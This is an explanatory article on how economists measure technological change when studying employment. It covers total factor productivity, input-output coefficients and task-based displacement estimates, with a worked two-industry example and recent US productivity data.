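# Measuring technological change in labour-market studies: total factor productivity, input-output tables and occupational efficiency compared

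## What is a study of technology and jobs trying to measure?

Most economists who study technology and jobs today compare changes in technology in a set of firms, industries or countries with changes in employment there, to estimate how many jobs the technology created or destroyed. Employment is the easier of the two to measure because statistical offices count workers and hours. They have no similar count of technology, so researchers use a proxy, usually one they can calculate from ordinary economic accounts. Three of these proxies are total factor productivity, the coefficients in input-output tables, and efficiency terms that economists infer for each occupation. They can give different answers about the same economy.

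### Technology in a formula

Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Technology and jobs*, take technology broadly, as the capability to turn a given set of inputs into outputs. They write it as a production function, a formula that links what goes into production with what comes out:

Q = A^Q f(A^L L, A^X X)

Q is output, adjusted for quality. L is labour, and X is all other inputs, including machines, materials and purchased services. If L covers only one kind of worker, X also includes the other kinds. The function f combines L and X, and output never falls when a producer uses more of either.

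The A terms represent technology. If A^L rises by a quarter, four workers supply as much effective labour as five did before. A rise in A^X makes the other inputs more effective, as when a mill wastes less cloth. A rise in A^Q increases the output from any given mix of inputs. Because Q accounts for quality, a better design that costs no more to make also counts as a rise in A^Q.

Researchers want to know how L changes when one of the A terms changes, but no A term appears in any record. A factory's books show how much it made, how many people it paid and what it bought. If output per worker went up, any of the A terms may have risen, or the factory may have bought more machines while all of the A terms stayed the same.

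There is also a dispute about whether the formula can represent automation, the kind of technology that worries people most. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, describes production as a list of tasks, each of which either workers or capital can perform. Automation moves tasks from workers to capital. A welding robot, for example, does the welding itself rather than making welders more effective. In the formula above, this changes f itself, by changing how much weight labour and capital carry, and Restrepo objects that models with fixed weights and rising A terms miss it. The A terms are still a useful shorthand, and both the productivity measures and the occupational ones come from formulas of this kind, but automation fits these formulas awkwardly.

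### Why researchers settle for stand-ins

*International Technology Diffusion* (Keller, 2004) reviews three indirect measures of technology: research and development spending, patents, and effects on productivity. Research spending is a noisy measure because the outcome of research is uncertain, and the standard international definition mostly covers innovation and leaves out imitation and adoption. A small number of patents account for most of the value, and firms leave a large share of their inventions unpatented. For questions about jobs, the omission of adoption is probably the most serious of these problems, since a firm hires or sheds people when it uses a technology, whoever invented it.

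Occasionally researchers can observe adoption itself. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, had records of which firms bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, among 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub. (Microsoft, where Dillon works, owns GitHub.) Simply comparing buyers with non-buyers would have been misleading, because early adopters were already hiring more people before Copilot existed, and the average monthly hiring rate at firms that never adopted it fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon instead used the timing of GitHub's contract reviews, which follow a schedule that predates Copilot and make it easier for a firm to buy a new tool. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs,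 and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower. For firms that adopted because of the review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring fell 29%, from roughly 55 hires to 39. Departures did not rise, and technical headcount did not measurably change.

These records are about as close as this literature gets to observing the adoption of new technology directly, but they cover only one product, at one vendor's customers, over two and a half years. Nobody has such records for every spreadsheet, forklift truck and machine tool that changed production over the past half-century, so studies that cover all industries or several decades use a proxy.

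Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to a weighted bundle of all inputs. When output grows faster than the bundle, researchers credit the difference to technology. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, call it an "omnibus" measure. Any kind of progress raises it, so they can apply it to every industry and decade. But researchers cannot tell from a rise in TFP alone whether machines took over tasks or workers became better at them.

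Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. An input coefficient is the amount of one input used to make one unit of an industry's output. The Leontief inverse, a matrix that economists calculate from these coefficients, gives the total output each industry must produce, directly and through suppliers, for one unit of each final product. Researchers treat a change in the coefficients as a change in technique.

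Occupational efficiency is how much effective work an hour in an occupation yields. It resembles A^L, but with a separate value for each occupation, and economists use a model to infer it from pay and employment. Hötte and colleagues found both the Leontief inverse and occupational efficiency used as measures of technology in the studies they reviewed.

### How technology adds and removes jobs

The same review sorts the possible consequences for workers into three effects, which differ in how directly they follow from the technology.

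The replacement effect is the most direct effect, in which technology lets producers make the same output with less labour. In the formula, the pure case is a rise in A^L while Q stays constant. The condition on Q matters because a firm whose workers become more productive may sell enough more to need as many of them as before, or may give the spare workers other work.

The reinstatement effect is the creation of new jobs or tasks for workers, in the same industry or elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the term for new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Hötte and colleagues also include the technicians who look after a new machine, extra work for colleagues whose own tasks are hard to automate, jobs at the firms that supply the machine, and jobs at customers who expand because their inputs have become cheaper.

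The last of these already comes close to the real income effect, in which technology lowers prices or raises incomes and the added spending raises demand for labour. Real income here is wages plus the returns to capital, divided by the price level. Any step in this chain can fail. A firm with little competition may keep the saving as profit, the gains may go to people who spend little of them, or buyers may not want much more of the product, however low its price. Hötte and colleagues accept evidence for a single step as support for the effect, but they acknowledge that it does not establish the whole chain.

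### Firm, industry, economy

Which of these effects a researcher can find depends on how far the data extend. For example, *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. The 598 that bought industrial robots were about 1% of the firms but had 20% of manufacturing employment. Their hours worked rose 10.9% relative to similar firms in the same industry. From that evidence alone, a researcher would conclude that robots create jobs.

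They then looked at competitors. Where robot adoption among a firm's rivals was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's own employment fell by 2.5%. Combining the two effects and weighting firms by size, they estimate that the sample's average adoption of 20 percentage points was associated with a 3.2% fall in industry employment, made up of a 0.7% gain at adopters and a 3.9% loss from the pressure on rivals. Robot buyers cut their costs and took business from other firms. Adopters may also have grown partly because promising firms were more likely to buy robots. Restrepo goes further, arguing that economists should expect employment to grow at adopting firms and that this growth is uninformative about the effect on total employment.

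The industry figure also leaves out any effect that cheaper manufactures had on employment in the rest of France. Autor and Salomons show how much industry and national patterns can differ. Across 28 industries in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007, employment grew more slowly, on average, where TFP grew faster, yet total employment grew in every one of those countries. One long-standing explanation is that people move from industries that are advancing quickly to those that are not, as long as the products of the two are poor substitutes, as televisions and haircuts are.

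The Copilot results are uncertain in the same way. Raymond and Dillon point out that the national effect could be milder than the firm-level one if the junior programmers whom the large adopters did not hire found work at smaller firms or in other technical jobs. It could also be worse, if the adopters are taking business from competitors who then cut jobs.

A study of technology and jobs has to decide whether to include the industries that make the machines. In 1959 the economist Luigi Pasinetti criticised Robert Solow's method of measuring technical change because it took capital as given, when capital is itself a product and its producers have technical change of their own. Solow replied with an imaginary economy in which robots alone make the consumer goods and workers alone make the robots. He granted that a cheaper way to build the robots would save labour in the robot industry, but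 did not see why it should count as progress in consumer goods. Sember (2024), in *The Solow-Pasinetti debate on the measurement of productivity*, recounts the exchange as an early sign of two incompatible views of economic growth. Every worker in Solow's example builds robots, so a study of the consumer-goods industry alone would never find an effect on employment.

### A two-industry economy

With real data, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is hard to tell a bad measure from a surprising result. In a small invented economy, the researcher decides what the technology does and can check a measure against a known answer.

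An example economy has two industries, goods and services. Each makes 120 units, sells 96 to final buyers (households, governments, investors and foreign customers) and sells the remaining 24 to the other industry. Making one unit of either product takes 0.2 units of the other industry's output, 0.5 workers and 0.3 units of capital. Everything, including labour and capital, has a price of 1, so a unit also costs 1 to make. Each industry employs 60 people, for a total of 120. In the goods industry, 40 of the 60 workers do routine work, meaning tasks that follow well-defined procedures. Pasinetti's objection applies in full because capital comes from outside the two industries, so the example doesn't count the jobs of anyone who builds the machines.

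Now change the goods industry in one of three ways, and leave services alone.

- **Automation.** Machines take over some routine work. Labour per unit of goods falls from 0.5 to 0.4, all of the cut in routine jobs, and capital per unit rises from 0.3 to 0.38.
- **Outsourcing.** Goods firms make the same cut in their own labour and buy the work from service firms instead. Purchased services rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per unit.
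- **Neutral case.** Goods firms get better at everything equally, and every input per unit falls by 2%.

Final demand stays at 96 of each product throughout. The Leontief inverse, calculated from the recipes, gives the output each industry needs to produce, and the number of jobs follows from that output.

| | Start | Automation | Outsourcing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services per unit of goods | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.196 |
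| Labour per unit of goods | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Capital per unit of goods | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.294 |
| Cost of a unit of goods, at the starting prices | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Goods output | 120 | 120 | 122.6 | 119.9 |
| Services output | 120 | 120 | 132.8 | 119.5 |
| Goods jobs | 60 | 48 | 49.0 | 58.75 |
| Services jobs | 60 | 60 | 66.4 | 59.75 |
| **Total jobs** | **120** | **108** | **115.4** | **118.5** |

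In this example, automation has a replacement effect and nothing offsets it. Goods production loses twelve routine jobs, leaving 28 routine and 20 other workers, and services are unaffected. The example also illustrates Restrepo's complaint. If inputs are used in fixed proportions, describing this change with A terms means saying that goods workers became 25% more effective and capital about 21% less effective, even though the machines are no worse and are just doing more of the work.

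Outsourcing looks the same within the goods industry, where output per worker rises from 2 to 2.5 in both cases. But 6.4 of the 11 lost jobs reappear in services. The other 4.6 disappear without any new technology, because 0.1 that used to go entirely on wages now buys services, and service firms spend only half of their revenue on their own workers. Counting only goods jobs would put the loss at more than twice its true size. A loose definition of reinstatement might include the new service jobs, even though goods firms may only have handed their payroll and cleaning to a contractor.

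In the neutral case, A^Q rises by about 2%. The loss is small and spread over both industries, because goods firms also buy slightly fewer services.

Holding final demand fixed deliberately excludes the real income effect, which is small in this example. Automation saves 0.02 on each of 120 units of goods, or 2.4 in total, and final spending is 192. If buyers spent the saving on more of both products, their purchases would grow by a little over 1%, but purchases would have to grow by 11% to bring back all twelve jobs. Cheaper goods alone would therefore restore only a small share of the jobs in this economy, though a larger saving, or a product that people were eager to buy more of, would change the result.

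Out of 120 jobs, 12 are lost to automation, 4.6 to outsourcing and 1.5 to the neutral improvement. Each measure should help explain these losses to a researcher who has only the accounts from before and after and does not know which of the three changes took place.

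## How is total factor productivity calculated, and what else ends up in it?

Total factor productivity (TFP) is calculated from an accounting equality. Producers pay out everything they earn from their output as wages and returns to the owners of capital, so the value of output equals the cost of the inputs. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the measure, shows that the two need not be equal when both are valued at the prices of an earlier year. If output doubles while the workers and machines stay the same, the value of output at the old prices doubles but the cost of the inputs does not change. TFP is the number by which that cost must be multiplied to equal the value of output, in this case 2.

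George Stigler published the first estimates of total factor productivity in 1947. Most economists now use the version Robert Solow derived in 1957, which connects the accounting to technology.

### The Solow residual

Solow began with a production function:

Q = A F(K, L)

K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. A rise in A increases output in the same proportion whatever the mix of labour and capital. In the notation of the first section, only A^Q can change, while A^L and A^X stay where they are. Growth in output then has three sources:

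growth of Q = e_K × growth of K + e_L × growth of L + growth of A

The e terms are elasticities. For example, e_L is the percentage by which output rises when labour alone rises by 1%. Nobody can observe it, but Solow found a substitute in the accounts. A firm in a competitive market keeps hiring until the last hour of work brings in exactly as much revenue as it costs. If the wage is w and the price of output is p, the last hour must therefore produce w/p units. The elasticity is that quantity multiplied by L/Q, which gives wL/pQ, or labour's share of revenue. The same reasoning gives capital's share. With s_L and s_K for the two shares, the growth of A is the only unknown left:

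growth of A = growth of Q − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L

Economists call the right-hand side the Solow residual. Solow applied it to US data for 1909 to 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled, and credited seven-eighths of the increase to technical change.

The official American figures are still calculated this way. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), capital input in private businesses outside farming grew 2.7% in 2025 and labour input grew 1.1%. Combined input grew 1.7%, which implies a weight of a little over a third on capital. Output grew 2.6%, so TFP rose 0.8%, calculated from unrounded figures.

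The residual equals the growth of A only under certain assumptions. One that is usually made is constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The shares of labour and capital then add up to one, so a statistician can assign to capital all the revenue that does not go to labour. This helps because firms own most of their machines and pay no visible rent on them. Hulten points out that only this shortcut requires constant returns, so anyone with a separate estimate of the return to capital does not need the assumption.

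The calculation also assumes competitive pricing. If firms can charge more than the cost of making one more unit, revenue shares no longer match the elasticities. The calculation assumes that firms fully use their workers and machines, because the accounts record how many there are but not how hard they work. Finally, it assumes that price indexes are accurate, because statisticians usually calculate the quantity of output by dividing sales by a price index.

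Solow's assumption about the form of technical change matters less for the arithmetic. If technology improves some inputs more than others, the residual is a weighted average of the improvements. When labour is half of costs, a 4% rise in A^L or a 2% rise in A^Q adds about 2% to TFP.

### Gross output, value added and output per worker

In the two-industry economy, goods firms buy services as well as labour and capital, and gross-output TFP counts all three inputs. Under automation, goods output stays at 120 and purchased services do not change. Labour falls by 20%, from 60 to 48, which reduces the input bundle by 10% because labour has a weight of 0.5. Capital rises by 26.7%, from 36 to 45.6, which increases the bundle by 8% because capital has a weight of 0.3. The bundle therefore shrinks by 2%, so TFP grows by about 2%.

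Unit cost gives the same number more quickly, because a 2% fall in unit cost at the starting prices is a 2% rise in TFP. Unit cost falls from 1.00 to 0.98 under both automation and the neutral change and stays at 1.00 under outsourcing, so TFP grows by 2%, 2% and 0 respectively. Using the average of the shares from before and after as weights, as official statisticians usually do, changes these results by at most about 0.1 percentage points, even though the changes in inputs are large.

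Value-added TFP is an industry's value added, meaning its output minus what it buys from other industries, relative to its labour and capital alone. In the example, a unit of goods contains 0.8 of value added, and automation cuts the labour and capital behind it from 0.8 to 0.78, or by 2.5%. The saving of 0.02 is the same as in the gross-output calculation, but the base is smaller, so the growth rate is larger. In general, value-added TFP growth is gross-output TFP growth divided by the share of value added in output, which here is 2% divided by 0.8. In an industry where value added is only a quarter of output, the value-added figure would be four times the gross-output figure. A researcher who compares two studies therefore needs to know which version each of them used.

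Either version handles outsourcing correctly. The error arises when purchased services are counted in the output but left out of the inputs. For example, dividing the number of units of goods by labour and capital alone would make outsourcing look like a 14% improvement in productivity.

Labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, has a similar weakness. In the goods industry it rises by 25% under both automation and outsourcing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks the growth of labour productivity into parts. Of the 2.2% increase in 2025, TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, extra capital per hour 0.9, and a more educated or experienced workforce 0.4. For individual industries, its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) counts energy, materials and purchased services alongside capital and labour. In American educational services, output per hour rose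 11.3% in 2024, with a significant contribution from the growth of purchased services relative to hours. Output grew 12.4% and combined inputs 11.0%, which leaves a little over 1% for TFP.

These industry figures use sectoral output, a variant of gross output. According to FRED's *Real Sectoral Output for Wholesale Trade*, it excludes sales among establishments within the industry. In the two-industry economy, no goods firm sells to another goods firm, so the two measures are equal.

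### Adding industries up

Economists calculate TFP growth for the whole economy by multiplying each industry's gross-output TFP growth by its Domar weight, which is the industry's gross output divided by GDP, and summing the results. In the example economy, GDP equals final spending of 192 and goods output is 120, so the Domar weight for goods is 120/192, or 0.625. TFP growth of 2% in goods therefore adds 1.25 percentage points to economy-wide TFP growth.

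Services have the same weight, so the two weights sum to 1.25. The sum exceeds one because service firms buy part of the goods firms' output, so an improvement in goods lowers their costs too. A weighted average with weights that sum to one would leave out this effect and give only 1%.

Counting inputs confirms the result. At the start the economy uses 120 of labour and 72 of capital, or 192 in total. After automation it delivers the same final products with 108 of labour and 81.6 of capital, or 189.6 in total. The saving of 2.4 is 1.25% of 192. After outsourcing, labour has fallen by 4.6 and capital has risen by 4.6, so neither total inputs nor TFP has changed.

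| Growth in | Automation | Outsourcing | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, goods | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Gross-output TFP, goods | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| Value-added TFP, goods | 2.5% | 0 | 2.5% |
| TFP, whole economy | 1.25% | 0 | 1.25% |

TFP separates outsourcing from a real saving in resources, which labour productivity cannot do. However, it gives the same figure for automation and the neutral change, although automation eliminated 12 jobs and the neutral change eliminated 1.5.

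Calculating total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't require knowing what the technology was, and governments already keep the accounts it uses. Official American estimates go back to 1948, and Hulten gives a rougher series by decade that starts in 1799. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity News Releases* cover 86 manufacturing industries. TFP also includes small improvements that nobody would think to list, such as a better factory layout.

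Because the measure is this general, the residual includes anything that changes output without changing the measured inputs. In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". Several of the errors are systematic, so they don't cancel out over many years and industries as random errors mostly would.

### Idle machines and effort

In a recession, firms usually keep more workers and machines than they need. If orders for goods fell by 5%, and goods firms kept all their workers and capital but bought 5% fewer services, output would fall by 5% and the input bundle by 1%. TFP would appear to fall by 4%, twice the size of the gain from automation, even though technology had not changed. The error reverses in the recovery.

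Swings like this are common in the official data. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, American TFP grew 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022 and grew 1.6% in 2023. In 2023 it fell in 70 of the 86 detailed manufacturing industries, and output fell in 64. Most manufacturing industries are unlikely to have lost technical knowledge that year.

In *A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity*, Fernald (2012) builds a series that tries to remove this error by adjusting for labour effort and for the number of hours a week that capital is running. He uses a method he developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball. The accounts don't record effort, so the method infers it from hours per worker, which surveys do record. A firm with more orders than it can comfortably fill will ask for longer hours and more effort at the same time.

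The correction can be larger than the thing it corrects. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page, as of August 2026, has these annualised growth rates for American business:

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Four-quarter average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| TFP | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | −0.3% | 1.1% |
| Utilisation | 1.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
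| TFP, adjusted for utilisation | 2.4% | 0.3% | −2.1% | −2.2% | −0.4% |

If the adjustment is right, the whole rise in TFP over the year came from firms working their people and machines harder. The adjusted series is still not a clean measure of technology. It fell at a rate of more than 2% a year in the first half of 2026, which is as hard to attribute to worsening technology as the fall in official TFP in 2022. The 2026 fall probably reflects errors in the quarterly data or in the hours-based estimate of effort. Averages over several years are safer, since firms cannot raise effort indefinitely.

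### Market power

Firms that can charge more than their costs distort the weights. Suppose goods firms sold for 1.25 a unit that costs 1.00 to make. Wages would then be 40% of revenue instead of 50%. If a statistician assigns to capital whatever is left after wages and purchased services, capital's weight rises from 30% to 44%, because the remainder now includes pure profit. With these weights, the 20% cut in labour under automation reduces the input bundle by only 8%, while the extra capital adds nearly 12%. TFP would appear to fall by almost 4%, although unit cost has fallen by 2%. The weights should therefore be shares of cost, but finding those shares requires an estimate of what capital costs, and economists disagree about how to make one.

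Market power also makes the residual respond to events unrelated to technology. Under Solow's assumptions, a shift in demand, such as a military build-up, should leave the residual unchanged. Robert Hall tested this prediction in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* and found that it failed in a great many industries, apparently mainly because of market power and increasing returns. An industry with high fixed costs needs less input per unit when it produces more, so a boom raises its measured TFP.

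Hulten sees no way to solve the markup problem within Solow's approach, which uses prices to avoid estimating the whole production function. The San Francisco Fed notes that its quarterly series does not correct for markups, because the quarterly data are too limited. The annual method of Basu, Fernald and Kimball does correct for them.

### Better products and cheaper imports

Errors in price indices can push measured TFP in either direction. If a product improves and the index misses the improvement, recorded output grows too slowly. In 1996 an official commission concluded that missed quality improvements were adding 0.6 percentage points a year to measured American consumer price inflation. An error of that size in output growth would equal all of official TFP growth between 2007 and 2019, which was 0.6% a year. Hulten tests the correction by extending it back to 1774, which lowers estimated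 income per head in that year from $765 to $202 at 1992 prices. That seems too low to live on, so the bias cannot always have been so big.

Computers show the opposite difficulty, because statisticians do account for their quality. If a manufacturer builds the same number of machines with the same staff, but the machines are twice as fast, recorded output roughly doubles and so does TFP. Buyers are better off, but the production workers are no easier to replace than before.

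Susan Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, found that computers and electronic products, a fairly small industry, accounted for most of the apparent strength of American manufacturing output and productivity. Economists had seen healthy output growth and falling employment in manufacturing as a whole and concluded that automation explained the job losses, but much of the output growth came from better chips. Houseman criticized this conclusion rather than the quality adjustments themselves. Researchers who use industry TFP can check whether the computer industry drives their results by leaving it out.

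Cheaper imports cause a different error. A price index normally follows each supplier's prices over time. When a firm switches from a domestic supplier to a foreign one that charges 30% less for the same thing, neither supplier has changed its price, so the index does not record the saving. Statisticians see lower spending at unchanged prices and conclude that the firm is using less. If goods firms made this switch for half of the services they buy, recorded services per unit would drop from 0.2 to 0.17 and measured TFP would rise by about 3%, even though the firms used as many services as before.

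*Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (2011), by Houseman, Christopher Kurz, Paul Lengermann and Benjamin Mandel, estimates that this effect overstated TFP growth in American manufacturing by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2007, and growth in real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 points. These errors are modest, but they are a problem for studies of jobs because offshoring both removes domestic jobs and raises measured TFP. A researcher who compares TFP with employment would therefore blame technology for some jobs that went abroad.

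### Investment that the accounts leave out

New technology often needs reorganisation before it raises productivity. Suppose goods firms hire three extra people for a year to retrain staff and redesign production around new software. Inputs rise from 120 to 123 while the output of goods stays the same, so measured TFP falls by about 2.5%. The firms have also produced a better way of working, but the accounts do not count it as output. When the three leave, measured TFP recovers. If the new methods then raise output further, measured TFP growth is too high, because the accounts do not count those methods as capital.

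Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call this pattern, a dip followed by a steep rise, *The Productivity J-Curve*. They estimate that, once hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software is included, American TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official measure. That is far larger than the other errors, but it is also the least certain estimate, because they inferred the hidden investment from the share prices of firms that invested in computers, and share prices reflect many other things.

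The idea has some support from history. In 1987 Solow wrote that "we can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, and Hulten reports that researchers traced part of the missing effect to information technology. When productivity growth was slow again, *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (Axios, 2018) reported Syverson's argument that new technologies have historically taken time to show up in productivity, and that the economy was in the middle of a large, invisible transition. This idea is difficult to refute while growth is low, because it predicts low growth first and high growth later.

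The accounts already treat some intangible spending as investment. Software, research and other intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7% growth in American capital input in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Counting them makes the accounts more complete but moves some technology out of the residual because, as Hulten explains, A captures only improvements that cost nothing. If a firm pays for research that is counted as capital, the ordinary return on it is part of capital's contribution, and only the benefit beyond that appears as TFP. Similarly, a better robot at the same price counts as TFP growth in the industry that makes it and as more capital in the factory that buys it, the treatment Solow defended against Pasinetti.

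### The 2026 figures and AI

American TFP rose 0.8% in 2025, after rising 1.5% in 2024. It grew by an average of 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 and about 2.1% from 1948 to 1973. The industry figures, published in November 2026, look weaker. According to Targeted News Service's summary, TFP grew in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade. A year earlier, the count was 13 of 21.

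Labour productivity has been growing faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in November that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase over the full year. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* commentary notes how much discussion there has been of a productivity revival. TFP is poorly suited to showing whether AI is responsible for the faster growth.

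The first problem is that AI's effect on TFP can be small compared with other movements in the measure. If AI cut unit costs by 2% a year, a large gain, in industries whose Domar weights add up to 0.2, it would raise economy-wide TFP growth by 0.4 percentage points. That equals the difference between average TFP growth in 2019–25 and in 2007–19. But changes in utilisation alone moved TFP by about 1.5 points in the year to mid-2026. Even the routine revision of the 2024 figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025), was 0.2 points.

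In a May 2026 speech, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, John Williams (2026), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed how policymakers might recognise a change in the trend as it happens. Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026) quotes his view that "real-time identification of structural change is extraordinarily difficult", and reports that he expects the economy to behave at first much as it would after a temporary increase. A run of good quarters in 2026 would therefore look about the same whether or not it was going to last.

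Industry data are slightly more informative. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP contributed 0.3 percentage points more to annual output growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, largely because the contribution from professional and technical services rose by 0.2 points. This industry includes software, law and consulting firms, where one would expect early gains from AI. But the period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, and a law firm's output is especially hard to price. TFP also includes the effects of organisational change and other efficiency improvements, so even a reliably measured increase in this industry could have come from remote work or better management.

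Weak TFP growth is also hard to interpret. If firms are spending heavily to reorganise around AI, the J-curve implies that measured TFP growth should be too low now. The 2025 slowdown is therefore consistent both with AI having little effect so far and with firms investing heavily in it. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how much time and money firms are putting into reorganisation, which the accounts behind TFP do not record.

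## Can total factor productivity tell labour-replacing technology from other kinds?

TFP in goods grows by 2% under both automation and the neutral improvement, so we cannot use it to tell whether 12 jobs or 1.5 are lost, or how much extra demand would bring them back.

Suppose goods firms pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price of goods falls from 1.00 to 0.98, and leave aside the feedback through services. After the neutral improvement, a unit of goods takes 0.49 workers, so the industry must sell about 122 units to keep its 60 workers, 2% more than before. After automation, a unit takes only 0.4 workers, and the industry must sell 150 units, 25% more than before. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Keeping the 60 jobs requires an elasticity of 1 after the neutral improvement and about 11 after automation.

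A single firm might face demand that responsive, because it can take customers from its rivals, as the French firms that bought robots did. A whole industry is unlikely to. The required elasticity is roughly the percentage fall in labour per unit divided by the percentage fall in price, and TFP growth gives only the fall in price.

### Production as a list of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo separate these cases with a model of the tasks that go into a product. A shirt needs design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, and also accounting, transport and sales. The model orders the tasks by how much advantage people have over machines, from least to most, with N as the last task. Capital can do every task up to a threshold, I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it.

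Automation is a rise in I. A rise in N adds new tasks at the end of the list, all of which go to people. Output, here meaning value added, is then:

Y = Π [Γ^(1/σ) (A^L L)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Γ)^(1/σ) (A^K K)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, A^L and A^K make labour and capital more effective in whatever they already do. The new term, Γ, is the task content of production: the share of tasks that people perform, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. It falls when I rises and increases when N rises. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the mix of two inputs responds to their relative price. Labour and capital are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. Π is the gain from giving tasks to whichever of the two is cheaper, and it appears in the accounts as TFP.

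The size of that gain follows from the cost of each task. If a machine does a task for 20% less than a worker, and the task accounts for 1% of the cost of the product, the product becomes 0.2% cheaper. Adding up all the newly automated tasks gives:

TFP growth from automation = share of costs in the newly automated tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

In the goods industry, machines take over work that cost 0.1 in wages per unit, which is 10% of the unit cost of 1.00. They do it for 0.08, a saving of 20%. TFP therefore grows by 10% of 20%, or 2%. Measured against value added, the automated work is 12.5% of costs and TFP growth is 2.5%, the same figures as in the accounts.

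The number of workers replaced depends on the share of tasks automated, not on how much money automating them saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it displaces workers but is only slightly cheaper than they were. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but, by most accounts, didn't do the job very well. In the table, only the cost of the machines in the goods industry changes.

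| Capital that replaces 0.1 workers per unit | Saving on the automated tasks | Fall in unit cost of goods | Goods jobs lost at unchanged final demand | Demand elasticity needed to keep 60 goods jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 1% | 0.1% | 12 | about 220 |
| 0.08 | 20% | 2% | 12 | about 11 |
| 0.02 | 80% | 8% | 12 | about 2.7 |

All three machines do the work of the same 12 people, but TFP hardly changes with the first and rises sharply with the third. If the demand elasticity were 3, goods employment would end at about 48 with the first machine, 51 with the second and 62 with the third. A researcher who compared three industries like these would find that jobs grew fastest where TFP did, and might conclude that none of the technologies replaced workers. The industry that lost the most jobs would show almost no measured technical change.

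The saving also depends on wages. At a wage of 0.8, the machines in the middle row would save nothing, because they and the labour they replace would both cost 0.08. At a wage of 1.2 they would save 0.04 per unit, twice as much as at a wage of 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation seems to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing workforces have made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

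Other kinds of technology can produce the same TFP growth as automation but affect workers differently. A 4% rise in A^L in the goods industry would raise value-added TFP by 2.5%, as automation does, because labour receives 62.5% of value added. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that such a rise increases the demand for labour if σ is greater than one minus labour's share, which is 0.375 here. New tasks increase it whatever the value of σ. Both results assume that output grows with productivity, whereas the two-industry economy holds final demand fixed. Automation can raise or lower the demand for labour even when output can grow.

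### Inferring displacement from labour's share

TFP does not contain Γ, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it from the labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers. In their model:

labour share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × (effective cost of capital / effective wage)^(1−σ))

The effective wage is the wage divided by A^L, and the effective cost of capital is the rental price of capital divided by A^K. An industry's labour share can change only through a change in relative prices, called the substitution effect, or a change in the tasks that people do. An estimate of the substitution effect is subtracted from the observed change in the labour share, and the rest is attributed to task content.

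For this they take σ to be 0.8, an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval. They also assume that A^L grew faster than A^K by 2% a year from 1947 to 1987 and by 1.46% a year from 1987 to 2017, the growth rates of labour productivity in those periods. With σ that close to one, the substitution effect is small. If the effective wage rose 10% relative to the effective cost of capital, an industry's labour share would rise only from 62.5% to about 63%.

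A fall in the labour share beyond what prices explain counts as displacement, meaning work lost to automation, and an unexplained rise counts as reinstatement. This assumes that an industry does not both automate and create new tasks within the same five-year window. If it does, the two effects partly cancel and the estimates of both are too low.

In the United States, the total wage bill per person grew 2.5% a year between 1947 and 1987. Displacement reduced it by 0.48% a year and reinstatement added 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out and productivity growth accounted for nearly all of the increase. Between 1987 and 2017, the wage bill per person grew 1.33% a year. Displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%, a net loss of 0.35% a year that added up to about 10% over the period. Displacement was higher in manufacturing, at about 1.1% a year, or 30% in total.

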